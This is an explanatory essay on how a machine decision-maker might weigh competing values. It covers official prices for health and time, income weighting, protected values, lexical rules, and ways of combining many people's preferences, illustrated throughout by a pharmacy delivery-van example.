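HHS derives the price of a QALY from the value of a statistical life, $14.1 million. A 40-year-old American can expect 33.6 more QALYs. HHS discounts future years, counting them for less than present ones. At 3 per cent a year, this reduces the 33.6 QALYs to 19.5. Dividing $14.1 million by 19.5 gives about $726,000 per QALY, once Kearsley corrects for rounding. A discount rate of 7 per cent raises the price by two thirds, to $1,205,000.

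England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses the QALY to decide which treatments the National Health Service should buy. If a new medicine costs £60,000 more than the existing treatment and adds two QALYs, its extra cost per QALY gained (its ICER) is £30,000. NICE compares the ICER with a threshold range, now £25,000 to £35,000, alongside other considerations. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 before 1 April 2026, according to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, NICE can accept ICERs as high as £100,000 to £300,000.

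NICE's threshold does not record any trade that patients made. NICE says that the government should decide how much a tax-funded health service spends. *Prescription Drugs* (Merron, 2026), a health minister's answer in Parliament, explains that the government agreed the increase as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States. The American price is more than ten times the English one, but HHS estimates what people would give up from their own incomes for a little more health, while NICE's range limits what a health service pays from a budget that other patients also need.

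### Damages

Courts also put prices on harm, and one of Sweeney's readers suggested checking his calculator against their awards. Court awards have an advantage over market prices because they can cover pain, disfigurement or a lost reputation, which people don't ordinarily buy or sell.

But damages are meant to compensate a known victim after the event, whereas a machine usually has to compare risks in advance. Damages also typically include lost earnings, so injuring a surgeon costs more than injuring a cleaner. Government analysts once valued lives by expected earnings too. The Department of Transportation dates this practice to the 1960s and 1970s and says it was widely thought to understate the loss, since we do not value our family and friends mainly for what they earn.

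In common-law countries, courts usually compensate customers for losses caused by a broken promise and award little or nothing for the breach itself. A designer who followed the courts in the van example would keep the weight of 0.1 per delay and drop the 0.1 per promise, so option B would fall from 1.0 to 0.5. Courts probably have their own reasons for not punishing every breach, such as the cost of litigation, that have little bearing on how a pharmacy should treat its customers, though it may be that promises deserve no separate weight. Many claims also settle privately, so published awards are a skewed sample.

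### Official prices in a machine

To price the van's two options, we can assume that a hospital admission means two weeks at half the patient's usual quality of life. If she is otherwise in full health, she loses 7/365, or 0.019, of a QALY. At $726,000 per QALY, averting an admission is worth about $13,900, and lowering the risk of one by 20 percentage points is worth about $2,800. Kearsley values an hour of unpaid time at $20.27, the median American wage after tax. If each late parcel wastes four hours, five of them cost $405. So the van goes to the first patient by a wide margin, and one admission counts as much as about 170 delays instead of 60.

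The decision depends on which official price the designer uses. At $50,000 per QALY, which is nearer to NICE's range, removing the first patient's risk is worth only $192, and the van does the routine round. The two options tie at about $106,000 per QALY. Prices from different institutions do not necessarily form one scale, even in the same currency. The $50,000 version combines a health service's spending limit with a price of time taken from private wages, and there is no reason to expect the ratio between them to match anyone's values.

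Even in the $726,000 version, the risk may be too large for the method's usual assumptions, because $2,800 is 14 per cent of the annual income of a patient who earns $20,000. The calculation also omits the hospital's costs and the promises.

Researchers on automated vehicles have adopted this method of calculation more readily than the prices used in it. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that risk management is a better guide for such vehicles than dilemmas about whom to kill. Risk management multiplies the probability of a harm by its magnitude, so a 0.01 per cent chance of a reactor meltdown that would kill 10,000 people counts as one expected death. Weighing that death against the cost of safety equipment requires a common scale for lives and money.

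The paper's driving example comes from a Google patent. A truck blocks a car's view of a traffic light, and the car must decide whether driving around it is worth the risk. A collision with an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, and multiplying the two gives a risk cost of 2. According to the paper, these magnitudes are only illustrative, and a real system would need different ones and might never exist.

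Other planners use their own scales instead of money. In *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, Pickering and Burnham (2022) convert both how much the car is crushed and the speed at which it hits a pedestrian into a common score that reflects the severity of injuries. The car then steers onto the path with the lowest score. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) multiplies the probability of a collision by a number for the harm.

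Such planners could take their injury weights from existing safety regulation. *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, part of an American analysis of a vehicle safety rule, prices a minor injury at $17,500, a critical one at about $4.2 million and a death at about $6.3 million. At these rates, one death counts as much as 360 minor injuries or one and a half critical ones. A car could also use official prices to decide when to slow down. At HHS's current rates, ten seconds of one passenger's time costs about 5.6 cents and a death costs $14.1 million, so a ten-second delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a death by more than 1 in 250 million. A designer can at least check such a figure against the behavior of careful drivers, which is harder with a magnitude of 20,000 with no unit.

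### Willingness to pay and income

How much people will pay depends on how much they have. Suppose the pharmacy sends the van wherever customers would pay the most in total. The first patient lives on $20,000 a year and would pay $200 to avoid her risk. The other five each live on $100,000 a year and would pay $50 to avoid a late parcel. The van goes to the five because their combined $250 is more than her $200, even though her $200 is a much greater sacrifice.

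Economists can correct for this by weighting each payment by income. They often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. An extra dollar then adds 1/income, which is 0.00005 for someone on $20,000 and 0.00001 for someone on $100,000, so it counts five times as much for the poorer person. The first patient's offer is now worth 200/20,000 = 0.01 and the other five offers together are worth 250/100,000 = 0.0025, so she gets the van.

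The Department of Transportation treats a person's price for safety as the benefit of a little more safety divided by the benefit of a little more wealth. Poorer people name lower prices partly because a dollar matters more to them. Multiplying the price by the benefit of a dollar reverses that division and leaves the benefit of safety, which is the quantity that belongs in the van's sum.

Using the logarithm is an assumption. More generally, the designer can divide each payment by income raised to a chosen power. With a power of 0, income has no effect. A power of 1 gives the logarithmic weights, and a power of 2 makes the poorer person's dollar count 25 times as much. Evidence about how people spend or take risks may help narrow the choice of power, but it cannot determine how much a machine should favour the poor.

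Estimates also differ on how steeply the price of safety rises with income. Kearsley assumes that it rises in proportion when projecting future values. If the same holds between people, someone on $20,000 would pay a fifth as much for the same safety as someone on $100,000, and the logarithmic weights would cancel the difference exactly. But in one estimate that the Department of Transportation cites, the price rises only 0.5 to 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. The poorer person would then pay about 41 per cent as much, and the same weights would make her safety count about twice as much as the richer person's.

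American agencies mostly avoid the problem by using one national value. The Department of Transportation and EPA both apply theirs regardless of age or income. This prevents a regulator from protecting rich districts first because their residents would pay more, but it corrects only how benefits are valued. Suppose a safety rule costs a poor household $1,000 per person and removes a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. At $14.2 million per life, the benefit is $1,420 per person and the rule passes, even if the household would have paid only $500 and needed the rest for rent. EPA acknowledges that its benefit-cost test does not account for who gains and who loses. A rule can pass if the winners could compensate the losers, even if no one requires them to.

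### What has no price

Income weights can only adjust a price that already exists. Nobody sells the experience of dealing with a pharmacy that keeps its word, at least not separately from the medicine, so the five promises have no market price to use as a weight. Some people would also refuse to name a price for certain goods, however much money they had.

When a calculation is otherwise in dollars, leaving a good unpriced tends to give it a weight of zero. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026, in an analysis of a rule on combustion turbines, EPA announced it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. EPA had earlier valued the health benefits of its 2024 standard for fine particles at up to $46 billion by 2032. It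 said its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision, and its administrator insisted that the agency still considers lives saved. But experts in Mother Jones' *In the eyes of Trump’s EPA, human health is now literally worthless* (2026) expected the change to favour weaker regulation, because the costs to companies remain in dollars.

A wide range would express EPA's reasonable concern about precision better than giving no value. HHS's high value for a statistical life is three times its low value, and an agent can do the calculation with each to see whether the verdict changes, which it could not do without any values.

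Willingness to pay is also hard to use as a measure when those at risk cannot pay. An infant, an animal or a person not yet born offers nothing for safety, and multiplying that amount by five still gives zero. The Department of Transportation gives infants the same value as everyone else, but that is a decision about how to treat them, not an observed price. EPA has also considered counting what people would pay to reduce risks to others. That would include a neglected animal, but only while someone with money cared about it.

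## Handling values that people refuse to trade

Fitted weights and official prices both assume that people will give up some of one good for enough of another, but many people say they would not. The pharmacist refuses any added risk of an admission, and someone else might keep every promise, whatever else is at stake. Psychologists use the term *protected value*, or sacred value, for a value that a person refuses to trade for any amount of another good.

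A single refusal to trade can make a survey's average unusable. If 99 pharmacists give an admission a weight of 6.0 and the hundredth calls its weight infinite, the average is infinite. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values*, describe this problem for surveys of willingness to pay, and add that people with conflicting absolute values can make any decision impossible. The designer therefore needs to know how literally to take the refusals.

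### How firm the refusals are

A *taboo trade-off* exchanges a sacred value for money or another secular good. The pharmacy would be proposing one if it auctioned the van's afternoon trip to the highest bidder. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) found that people responded to such proposals with moral outrage and with "moral cleansing", which means reaffirming the values under threat. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with the exchange when somebody redescribes it as routine or as a tragic trade-off, in which every option sacrifices something sacred. For example, the pharmacy could present its auction as routine by calling it "priority delivery", and few people might object.

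Baron and Leshner tested how readily people give up their refusals when questioned. In their first experiment, an interviewer read 50 students a list of thirteen actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or building a water system with pipes that contain lead. For each action, the students said whether it was never acceptable, however great the benefits, or acceptable if the benefits were great enough. They chose "never" 57 per cent of the time overall, with rates from 28 per cent for eating tuna when the boats kill dolphins to 90 per cent for a company dumping its trash in a river. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify each action they had ruled out. They could do this for about half of their refusals, but withdrew only about a tenth of them.

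A later experiment with a comparison group found a larger effect. When the researchers asked people to think of counterexamples to particular refusals, protected values fell from 48 to 34 per cent of answers on those items and hardly changed on the others. People could take the request as a hint that their first answer was hasty, so some may have changed it to please the researchers.

The experiment most relevant to a value function varied the probability of harm. Forty-nine people played a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several species. In some cases, participants expressed a protected value by saying that the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm at all, or not even then. When the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, they still approved the wheat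 in 43 per cent of these cases. Approval fell to 28 per cent at 1 in 100,000, 10 per cent at 1 in 1,000 and 7.5 per cent at 1 in 10. In cases without a protected value, approval fell from 86 to 34 per cent over the same range.

An absolute refusal would not vary with the odds like this. Baron and Leshner concede that some people may treat a tiny chance as zero, and so have not agreed to trade anything. But in a further experiment, people with protected values also accepted more when the harm was smaller, and were about as sensitive to its size as everyone else. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That may be too dismissive, since people did not approve even at 1 in 10 million in most of the wheat cases with a protected value.

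The form of the question can even reverse the result. In one scenario, a dam threatens 20 species of fish, and opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out some species downstream. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices*, asked one group of students for the largest number of downstream extinctions at which they would still open the dam. Students with protected values gave lower numbers than the others, as if they cared less about the total number of species saved. A second group was asked whether they would open the dam if it caused 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 extinctions, and in that group students with protected values accepted higher numbers than the others.

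Bartels and Medin suggest that the open question draws attention to whether one may do any harm at all, whereas the series implies that some trade is acceptable. They compare this to an heirloom that its owner would rather not sell at any price. If she does decide to sell, her respect for it may lead her to insist on the best price she can get. A designer can therefore obtain an exchange rate by using the series, though some of the willingness to trade comes from being asked in that way.

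### Infinite weights and rules of conduct

Taken literally, a refusal to trade a value for any amount of something else means that the value has infinite weight. This fits badly with the wheat answers, and it also prevents an agent from preferring a smaller risk to a larger one. If an admission has infinite weight, a 20-point risk of one and a one-in-a-million risk are both infinitely bad, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite. If both trips left somebody with a slight risk, both would score minus infinity, and the van could not use the scores to choose between them.

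Another explanation is that the refusal expresses a rule about what one may do, not a weight on outcomes. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that people care about their participation in a transaction as well as its consequences. For example, people with a protected value for forests say that they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change neither the share price nor anyone's behaviour, and so would not affect the forests.

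A rule of this kind applies to the agent's own conduct. Suppose the pharmacy could break one promise to enable a rival pharmacy to keep three. A sum that counts every promise kept, whoever made it, is higher if the pharmacy breaks its promise, by 0.3 to 0.1. Someone who thinks the pharmacy must keep its word would refuse, and no positive weight on promises in that sum can reproduce her answer. The designer would have to use a *constraint*, which excludes the action before the agent computes any values.

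Evidence is mixed on which rules people hold. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with protected values objected more strongly to harmful acts than to harmful omissions. By contrast, Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values*, found that in environmental scenarios protected values were associated with duties to act more often than with prohibitions. In the same study, framing affected people with few protected values but not those with strong ones.

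Both findings are compatible with rules of conduct, since a duty to rescue is as much a rule as a ban on harming. But a pharmacist whose rule is "do not break a promise" would do the routine round, while one whose rule is "help the patient in danger" would go to the first patient. In experiments by Bartels (2008), moral rules affected people's approval of a harmful decision when they judged it by itself. When they judged both options together, total harm affected their approval, but the difference between doing harm and allowing it did not. A dispatcher always has both trips to consider, so people's judgments of single actions may be a poor guide to what she would think right.

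### Hard choices

Some people decline to state an exchange rate because they believe the two goods are too different to share a scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang has a more precise version of this idea. In a workshop draft in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) argues that AI designers wrongly assume that one option must be better than, worse than or equally good as another. She adds a fourth relation, *parity*. Two options are on a par when each is better in some respects and they differ greatly in kind, but they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. People can still choose rationally between options on a par, unlike between goods that cannot be compared at all.

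The argument for parity relies on small improvements. Suppose the pharmacist knows all the facts and judges neither trip better. If the trips were equally good, adding a sixth parcel to the routine round would make it the better trip. If she still cannot rank them after that addition, they were not equally good.

One objection is that she may just be unsure which trip is better, since adding one more parcel would not resolve that uncertainty either. Chang replies with cases in which the chooser has all the information. Someone tasting two very different teas can judge that neither tastes better to her, and that slightly improving one would not make it taste better than the other. This gives some support for parity, but people can be wrong even about their own tastes. The kidney studies found that people's answers varied most when the options scored close together, and noise around a definite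 ranking could look much like parity. Chang accepts that a design that allows for hard cases could be useful even if parity is the wrong interpretation of them.

One version of the design gives each value a range of weights instead of a single number. Suppose an admission may weigh anything from 4.0 to 8.0. Option A is then worth between 0.8 and 1.6, and B is still worth 1.0, so neither is clearly better. A sixth parcel raises B to 1.2, which is still inside A's range, so the choice stays hard. With five parcels, the agent would do the routine round if the added risk were below 12.5 percentage points and go to the first patient if it were above 25. In between, it would report a hard choice and hand the decision to a person.

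Chang thinks this person can respond in two ways. One is to *commit*, which means putting herself behind one of the considerations and so giving it value it did not have before. If the pharmacist commits to health over punctuality, the agent makes the smallest change to its weights that puts A ahead while preserving its earlier rankings. Here it would raise the bottom of the range from 4.0 to just over 5.0, and for later five-parcel rounds the hard zone would shrink to between 12.5 and 20 points. The other is to *drift*, which means choosing A for good reasons but without that commitment. The agent then records the choice and leaves its weights unchanged.

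On this view, the agent cannot replace the pharmacist by predicting her answer, because the new value depends on her making the commitment. The agent's later decisions will also depend on which hard cases it happens to meet first. Chang accepts this because people's values develop through the choices they face. She also accepts that frequent referrals may make the agent too slow for some uses. A pharmacy might tolerate one telephone call an afternoon, but an agent driving a car would have no time to consult anyone before a collision.

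Parity is also a better explanation of hesitation than of refusal to trade. A pharmacist who would never break a promise has no difficulty deciding where the van should go, but the designer still has to decide whether the agent should obey her rule.

### Strict priority and thresholds

The simplest way to obey such a rule without infinite numbers is *strict priority*, also called lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order. The agent compares the options on the most important value and looks at the next value only if the options tie. Sweeney's two levels of conscience work this way.

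If averting admissions comes first, option A ranks higher at an added risk of 20 percentage points, as before, and still does at one in a million. Baron and Leshner point out that a policy turns a probability into a frequency. If the pharmacy faced this choice a million times, choosing A each time would avert about one admission but lead to five million late parcels and as many broken promises.

Under strict priority, lower values also rarely affect the choice, because they count only when the higher values tie exactly. Suppose each late parcel adds a one-in-a-million risk of admission, and the first patient's added risk is three in a million. The van now does the routine round, since that removes a risk of five in a million rather than three. The promises don't affect this choice because the two risks aren't equal.

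If promises come first, the van does the routine round whatever the risk, even if the first patient is certain to end up in hospital, because B keeps five promises and A keeps none. Few pharmacists would accept this once they saw the case, and most would presumably add an exception for emergencies.

That exception amounts to a threshold. Suppose the pharmacy keeps its promises unless the first patient's added risk is at least 5 percentage points. The van then goes to her if the added risk is 20 points but not if it is one in a million, so the rule avoids both extremes. But it sends the van in opposite directions at 4.9 and 5.1 points, although no patient would see much difference between those risks. A 5-point risk also takes priority whether five parcels are promised or five hundred.

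Two patients in the same street, each with an added risk of 4 percentage points, would not trigger the exception, although their combined risk is greater than that of one patient at 5. The designer could add up the risks of everyone on a trip, but then 50,000 patients with a one-in-a-million risk each would also reach the threshold. The rule would again allow many small risks to be traded against other goods, which it was supposed to prevent.

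The designer still has to choose the threshold. A threshold of 16.7 points, the break-even risk in the original sum, gives the same verdicts as the sum as long as five parcels are waiting.

### Programs that rank values

MoralDM, which Morteza Dehghani and colleagues presented in 2008, was an early attempt to model how people decide when protected values are involved. The program compares outcomes by order of magnitude, treating differences as negligible or vast, so a protected value can dominate ordinary gains. In the van case, it would be difficult to decide how to rank a very small risk of admission. Ranking the risk as high as an admission itself would bring back strict priority. If its low probability moved it down to the rank of a late parcel, the boundary between the ranks would serve as a threshold.

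A recent benchmark makes its boundary explicit. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, built 98 versions of the trolley problem in small grid worlds, where an agent has to reach a goal while trolleys threaten people, animals and robots. They rank the relevant norms in a "morality chain" and score the agent on each norm from 0 to 1. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each norm above it has the weight

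(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in score that should matter. With β at 0.01, two norms get weights of 200 and 1, and a third norm on top would get 20,200.

In the van example, the norm against avoidable admissions ranks above the norm of keeping promises. The score on the first norm is 1 minus the added risk the van leaves in place, and the score on the second is the share of promises kept. Option A gets 200 × 1 + 0 = 200 and option B gets 200 × 0.8 + 1 = 161, so the van goes to the first patient. If the added risk were one in a million, however, B would get almost 201 and be chosen. The two options tie when the added risk is half a percentage point. The chain is therefore a weighted sum, with an exchange rate that follows from β, even though it looks like strict priority. Because the second norm counts the *share* of promises kept, the tie stays at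 half a point whether five or fifty parcels are waiting.

Rosen and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning and reported results for 14 combinations of scenario and chain. An agent trained only to reach its goal never scored above 0.52. An agent trained on the task reward minus a multiple of the moral cost came first in all 14 combinations, with scores from 0.79 to almost 1.00. Constrained policy optimisation, which limits the moral cost instead of subtracting it, usually came second, with scores from 0.47 to 0.91. Another method that limits the moral cost did worse than random behaviour in all but one combination.

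The agent that put everything on one scale followed the ranking best. This does not show that one scale is morally right, because the researchers chose the ranking and the cost reflected it. High scores can also be easy to get, since random behaviour scored 0.955 in one scenario involving self-sacrifice. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that their chains cannot represent a dilemma in which two norms have equal force, so no chain can describe a pharmacist who ranks health and promises equally.

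An agent can also learn its ranking from corrections. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, describes a robot that delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People may fall into the river if the robot bumps into them, and others may fall in by accident and drown. The robot reasons with default rules, each of which links a fact to a duty unless a higher-ranking rule overrides it. One rule gives the robot a duty to rescue anyone in the water, and another gives it a duty not to push anyone on the bridge.

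At first the robot may know neither rule. When it fails in a duty, a "moral judge" tells it which duty it neglected and which fact was the reason for that duty, and the robot adds the rule or changes the order of priority. Separate neural networks turn the duties into movements. One learns to carry out rescues, and another predicts which step would push somebody, so that the program can block it. The thesis describes the judge as an authority such as a group of stakeholders, but in the experiments the judge was a set of hard-coded rules, which taught the robot to put rescue above not pushing. The prototype shows that an agent can learn a consistent order of priority from feedback. It is doubtful that people would supply a consistent order, given how often they contradicted themselves about kidney patients.

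Suppose the van's agent learned in this way. On the afternoon when the first patient's added risk is 20 points, it starts the routine round, and the pharmacist corrects it. It learns that a patient at risk outranks a promise, and a week later it abandons five customers to spare a patient a one-in-a-million risk. If she corrects it again, it may reverse the order and get the next serious case wrong. The agent ranks types of reason, so the amount of risk has no effect unless the designer gives it separate facts for high and low risk, divided by a threshold. Dargasz discusses the neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a criticism of the approach, and suggests that future work use expected outcomes to set priorities.

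### The reply from a single scale

Defenders of a single scale can answer that these designs hide the exchange rate without removing it. An agent that visits the first patient at an added risk of 20 points, but does the routine round at 10, acts as if preventing one admission were worth between five and ten routine rounds. A 5-point threshold implies a value of 20 rounds, and the two-norm chain implies 200 times the value of keeping all five promises. Tetlock reports that economists insist scarcity makes even taboo trade-offs unavoidable. The pharmacy had already made one before the van left, when it spent money on something else instead of a second van that would have removed the conflict.

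In principle, if an agent always put admissions first, its choices would imply no finite rate for trading them against other outcomes. But the pharmacy's owners would then have to devote every van and every hour to reducing ever smaller risks. In practice, they would stop somewhere, and the stopping point would imply a rate.

The reply is right that every decision implies a limit on the rate, but the decisions need not all share one rate. The 5-point threshold makes an admission worth 100 late parcels, each with its broken promise, when five parcels are waiting, and 1,000 when fifty are waiting. A defender of the single scale would call this inconsistent. A pharmacist following a rule of conduct could answer that she was never counting parcels, and that a rate inferred from her behaviour is not her reason for acting.

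Before the agent uses her rule, she would still benefit from checking how many late parcels it allows to avert one admission. If 1,000 seems too many, she can raise the threshold for large rounds, but the rule will then depend on the number of parcels after all.

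## Combining the values of many people and several theories

Even if every pharmacist could state her weights exactly, a designer would still have to combine them, and the method of combination can change which option is chosen. Suppose three pharmacists all give parcels and promises the original weights, so each scores option B at 1.0. They give averting an admission weights of 4, 4 and 10, so at an added risk of 20 percentage points they score option A at 0.8, 0.8 and 2.0. If the designer adds the scores, A wins by 3.6 to 3.0 and the van goes to the first patient. If the designer uses a majority vote, B wins by two to one and the van does the routine round. The average of the three weights is 6.0, the figure in the original sum, but none of the pharmacists holds that weight.

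Baum and Slavkovik distinguish *moral aggregation*, which combines the considerations that bear on an option, from *social aggregation*, which combines the judgments of different people. Adding up five late parcels is moral aggregation, and polling three pharmacists is social aggregation. Baum and Slavkovik argue that somebody must still decide who gets a say, in what form and under which rule, so social aggregation only moves the problem of choosing a moral theory, which designers often hope it will remove. With the three pharmacists, for example, the choice between adding and voting determines where the van goes.

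The result of moral aggregation also depends on the method used. In Baum and Slavkovik's example, a program must decide whether to censor a famous war photograph of a naked child. Censoring it has one point in its favour, the protection of children, while leaving it up has two, historical importance and public access. Leaving it up scores higher if the program counts points, but both options could get a negative score if the program uses only the most decisive consideration for each.

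They also think some decisions should stay with individuals. Someone who believes nudity is wrong may want their phone to block nude images, and other users' opinions are irrelevant to that choice. But the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can always leave such private matters to individuals and also follow every unanimous preference.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three conditions:

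- Each person's preferences among prospects meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The group's preferences meet them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.

It follows that the group's value function is a weighted sum of the individuals' value functions, plus a constant. If the group also prefers a prospect whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, all the weights are positive. The weighted sum is surprising because none of the conditions involves addition. The third condition makes the group's value depend only on the individuals' values. All of these values are probability-weighted averages, so mixing two prospects must mix the group's values in the same proportions as the individuals', and only a weighted sum always does this.

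The theorem does not determine how much weight each person should get. With equal weights, the van goes to the first patient. With weights of 3, 3 and 1, A totals 6.8 and B totals 7.0, so the van does the routine round instead. Using equal weights requires a separate argument and a common unit for the three pharmacists' values.

Critics have attacked the second condition, independence. Suppose two patients face the same risk and the van can reach only one of them. If the two choices are equally good, independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than always choosing the patient whose name comes first in the alphabet. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin is fairer because it gives both patients a chance. Harsanyi held that the rules of rational choice apply to groups too. A defender of the condition could also count unfairness as part of the outcome, but the designer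 would then have to decide how much weight to give it.

Sen and, later, John Weymark questioned whether the numbers that Harsanyi's theorem adds up measure welfare. These are von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers, which represent a person's choices among risky prospects and may not measure how well off she is. If they do not, the theorem is a convenient way to write down the group's preferences, but it does not show that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare.

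The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose one pharmacist puts the first patient's added risk at 30 points and the weight of an admission at 3, while another puts them at 10 points and 9. Both score A at 0.9 and prefer B. If the designer averages their risks and weights separately, to 20 points and 6, A scores 1.2 and the van goes to the first patient even though both pharmacists prefer B. It is probably better to agree on the risks first, using hospital records, and then combine only the weights.

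### Comparing one person's units with another's

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't fix the unit of each person's values, and we can't tell which unit is right from a person's choices alone. For example, we can divide all of the third pharmacist's values by four, so that A is worth 0.5 to her and B 0.25, without changing any of her choices. But the totals are now 2.1 for A and 2.25 for B, so the van does the routine round.

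This problem did not show in the opening example because all three pharmacists had the same weights on parcels and promises. Their exchange rates are 40, 40 and 100 half-day delays per admission, which average 60. The designer could just as well set the value of an admission at 1 for everyone. The weights on a delay, and on a promise, would then be 0.025, 0.025 and 0.01. These average 0.02, which implies 50 delays per admission, and at that rate A and B tie.

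Fitting weights to people's choices gives the weights a unit, but people who choose more consistently get larger weights, so averaging the raw weights gives them more influence. This may be reasonable if the less consistent people were careless, but it is less reasonable if they found the questions hard.

Another method rescales each person's values so that her worst option scores 0 and her best scores 1. With only A and B to choose from, this is the same as a majority vote, and B wins. If the designer adds the option of leaving the van in the yard, which everyone ranks last, the pharmacists' scores become 0.8, 0.8 and 1 for A, and 1, 1 and 0.5 for B. A now wins by 2.6 to 2.5, although nobody would choose the added option.

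Comparisons of welfare between people are not entirely arbitrary. Hardly anyone doubts that a hospital stay is worse for one customer than a late parcel is for another. Harsanyi proposed making such comparisons by imagining an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Two people who try this may still disagree, so the designer would have to choose whose comparisons to use.

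### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule meeting three conditions can always turn people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. The conditions are that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, that its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person dictates the result.

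Majority voting fails because it can rank the options in a circle. Suppose the van could also make a trip to a care home, option C. One pharmacist ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Arrow's theorem does not explain the conflict in the opening example, because with two options a majority vote meets all the conditions. It also does not rule out adding numbers that share a common unit, because totals always give a consistent ranking and the totals for A and B do not depend on which other options are available. But Sen showed that numbers do not avoid Arrow's result if each person's unit is arbitrary. Stretching everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1 still fails, because adding the yard changed the group's ranking of A and B.

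Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, because it depends on treating people's preferences as incomparable and on giving voters no reason to lie. The point about comparability is right, provided the designer can defend a common unit. But giving voters no reason to lie is a condition of a different theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s.

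### Voting with models of voters

Noothigattu and colleagues used the Moral Machine data to build a system in which statistical models stand in for voters. It works in four steps:

1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes. They had about 18 million of these.
2. Fit a set of weights to each person's choices.
3. Average the weights across people to get a single summary model.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the summary model to predict how the population would rank the available options, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

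They intend the last step only for cases where the car has no technical way out and the law does not settle what to do.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters here, although voting rules often disagree. The summary model gives each option an average value and adds random variation of the same size to each. If A has a higher average than B, any ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. Any rule that treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in somebody's ranking, must then accept the option with the highest average value. Most of the common voting rules meet these conditions. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) shows that the same option also wins under other definitions of when one option beats another, including majority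 preference.

This agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the averaging in step 3 has already removed most of the disagreement. The summary model for the three pharmacists has a weight of 6.0 on admissions and, in its logistic version, predicts that 55 per cent of the population would choose A. Every common voting rule therefore selects A, even though two of the three pharmacists would favour B by their own weights.

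Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how averaging affects minorities. They assume two groups, each with uniform views, and treat each group's weights as a vector of fixed length. The average vector points between the two, but closer to the majority's than the groups' sizes would suggest. By their formulas, a minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of disputes if the groups disagree on half of all cases, and about 13 per cent if they disagree on five cases in six.

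Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the two pharmacists with weights of 4 claim that their weights are 2, the average falls to 4.7, A's score falls to 0.93, and B wins. Feffer and colleagues show that a majority can always misreport its views so that the average matches its true views. Whenever the groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are similar in size and nearly opposite in their views, there may be no such point.

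Taking the median weight, 4 here, removes the incentive to exaggerate. But with two uniform groups, the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues also consider picking one person at random and following that person's values. The minority then wins in proportion to its size and nobody gains by lying, but many people would find choosing a car's ethics at random alarming. Feffer and colleagues suggest that people should discuss their disagreements as well as vote on them. Some minorities may not be entitled to win their share of disputes, however. If a fifth of pharmacists wanted to serve their friends first, few people would want the van to do so on a fifth of its trips.

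### Deciding what to rule out

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* proposes rules only for deciding which options a society can accept, and leaves the choice among them for later. Each voter says how much she values each option and which ones she approves of. The rules block an option if too few voters approve of it, if it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or if a decisively better option is available.

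The simplest rule accepts every option that at least half of the voters approve of, which gives minorities no protection. The paper therefore adapts an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, which gives each group veto power in proportion to its size. If there are 100 pharmacists, 30 of them can block an option if they all disapprove of it and all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, provided that set contains more than 70 per cent of the options. However, an unpopular option can survive if its opponents do not agree on which options are better.

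In the version the paper recommends, a group's power to block an option depends on the group's size relative to the number of people who approve of that option. If the other 70 pharmacists approve, the 30 can block the option by agreeing only that more than 57 per cent of the options are better (1 − 30/70). A majority that disapproves of an option can always block it. These veto rules need no common unit of value because they use only rankings and approvals.

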